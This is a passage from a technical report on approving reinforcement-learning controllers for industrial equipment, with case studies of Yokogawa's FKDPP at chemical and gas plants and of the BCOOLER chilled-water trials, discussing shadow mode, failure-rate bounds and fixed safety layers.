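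A frozen policy is the easiest to approve because the deployed controller is the one the engineers tested. But it can't adapt when the gripper pads wear or a new supplier's parts are slippery.

Off-policy learning works well with batch updates, such as the weekly ones in CAL's advertising software, because a copy of the policy can train on logged experience while the approved policy keeps working. But a week (168 hours) without a failure on one arm shows only that the new policy fails less than once in 56 hours, and a week without a failure on 30 arms shows only that it fails less than once in 1,680 hours. Each new version therefore has to pass the same staged tests, including jammed parts, a lost camera and a handover at full speed. The protective layers must stay the same, and the previous policy must be ready to take back control.

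*Shadow mode* can add some evidence before a new version takes over. The policy receives live sensor readings and computes commands, but the software only logs them. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, makes shadow mode the third step in its planned route to production, after simulation and tests on a small physical rig and before supervised control of non-critical equipment. The paper correctly describes shadow mode as free of risk. But like an old log, it can't show what would happen when the new policy's commands differ from the existing controller's, because the existing controller still chooses every action.

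If the policy learns in service, the safety case has to rest on the fixed layers. SAC usually updates its policy at every step, so no version lasts long enough to test. The engineer has to assume that the policy might send any command at any time, and show that the speed monitor, the light curtain and the relay would still keep the robot safe.

The rate D can also rise without warning as the policy changes, so the software should monitor it. Suppose the safety case assumes at most one protective stop per 10,000 hours. At that rate, thirty arms together would average about half a stop per week. Three or more stops in one week would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so seeing that many is a good reason to go back to the last approved policy and find out what changed.

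### Learned controllers already at work

Chemical plants and large buildings have used reinforcement learning on real equipment for long enough to provide some evidence.

| Site | Did it learn on site? | Was it off-policy? | Protection that stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, distillation column | No, it learned in a simulator and engineers later revised it | Not stated | Interlocks, emergency shutdown, ordinary control system |
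| Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, acid gas removal | It trained in a simulator; later learning not stated | Not stated | The plant's existing safety functions |
| Two commercial cooling plants | Yes, with daily retraining | No, though it reused stored data | Building system's safety checks, rule-based controller |

The distillation column in the first row is in Yokkaichi, Japan, and separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automation couldn't hold the liquid level steady when the weather changed, so operators set two valves by hand. Yokogawa, an industrial automation company, trained a controller for the valves with an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP).

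Yokogawa (2022) describes an 18-month project in which FKDPP first learned in a simulator that engineers built from the plant's design information. The team then checked FKDPP's decisions against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. For a while, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators typed the suggested valve settings into the control system. This is a step beyond shadow mode because the plant responded to the settings, but a person saw each one first.

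The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days, or 840 hours, in January and February 2022. The products met their specifications. Staff could stop the controller and return to normal control. Some operators phoned a manager to ask whether they should, because the controller was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems, 40% less steam than under manual control, and a formal decision by ENEOS Materials to adopt the system. These are the companies' own figures. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant, but the later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. This discrepancy matters for approval because, if the model changed, the first 840 hours are evidence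 about the earlier version.

By the 3/n rule, 840 hours without a failure put the failure rate below one in 280 hours. A full year without a failure would put it below one in 2,920 hours, but that limit is still about 340 times higher than one in a million. The year of operation is therefore good evidence that the controller works and saves steam, but the safety of the column depends on the existing interlocks and emergency shutdown.

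The later deployment, at the Fadhili gas plant, is larger in scope. Yokogawa announced in October 2025 that several FKDPP agents were controlling the removal of acid gases from natural gas there. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the companies introduced the agents in three phases. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and steam, and about 5% less power, with a detailed evaluation still under way. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its plant control system with AI functions as standard.

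Yokogawa's accounts of these projects don't describe a cost critic or a safety budget. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed FKDPP with Yokogawa, stresses the design of the reward function, which includes knowledge of how such plants work.

The cooling trials come closer to the methods in this report. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) controlled the chilled-water plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes their controller, BCOOLER, chose settings such as water temperatures and pump flows. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, which software could enforce exactly, and 24 on later sensor readings, which BCOOLER had to predict.

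Ten neural networks made those predictions. BCOOLER discarded any action for which

$$\mu + \sigma > u ,$$

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ their standard deviation and u the limit. (For a lower limit, the signs reverse.) This is much like CAL's cautious cost estimate, except that BCOOLER applies it to each action before taking it. From the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty, and 5% of the time it explored.

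Luo, Paduraru and colleagues retrained the networks every day on stored data from earlier days. The training targets were the energy use and sensor readings measured over the next 15 minutes, so the networks learned what had happened under the earlier policies. An off-policy critic would have predicted what would happen next under the current policy. The researchers considered using one but rejected it, partly because off-policy training is known to cause problems with recorded data.

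They also found the old logs of limited use. The rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data as BCOOLER, but it nearly always did the same thing in the same conditions, so networks trained on that data could predict energy use well without using the actions at all. The researchers ended up training on BCOOLER's own data alone. They also wrote tests based on known physical relationships, such as how energy use changes when the plant runs one chiller instead of two, and used the combined score on these tests as the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. A similar test for the conveyor arm would check that the cost critic predicts a higher cost when a swing gets faster or closer to the frame.

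Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the rule-based controller alternating daily. After adjusting for weather and demand, BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some violations came from limits that were too tight for either controller to meet.

The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only when an operator flipped a switch. The rule-based controller took back control automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set amount or found no permitted action. People on either side could also switch BCOOLER off. The building's own system checked every command and could change it.

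One of BCOOLER's successes shows why maintenance belongs in the safety case. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so BCOOLER learned to save energy by setting that chiller to 47°F, which produced water at the 45°F limit. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor to match the main one, the same setting would have produced water at 47°F, over the limit, until retraining corrected the setting.

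These trials haven't yet led to much documented use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes them as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source, although Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used there. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) traces learned cooling control to off-policy actor-critic methods, with reported cost savings in the low double digits, and finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

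The cooling plants also allowed more time to respond to a bad decision than any conveyor arm does. BCOOLER made one decision every five minutes, and a bad one usually resulted in warm water. The arm makes 6,000 decisions in the same time, and at 1 m/s it covers the last 10 cm to the frame in a tenth of a second. An operator in Yokkaichi had time to phone and ask whether to stop the AI, but the light curtain and relay beside the arm have to stop it automatically.
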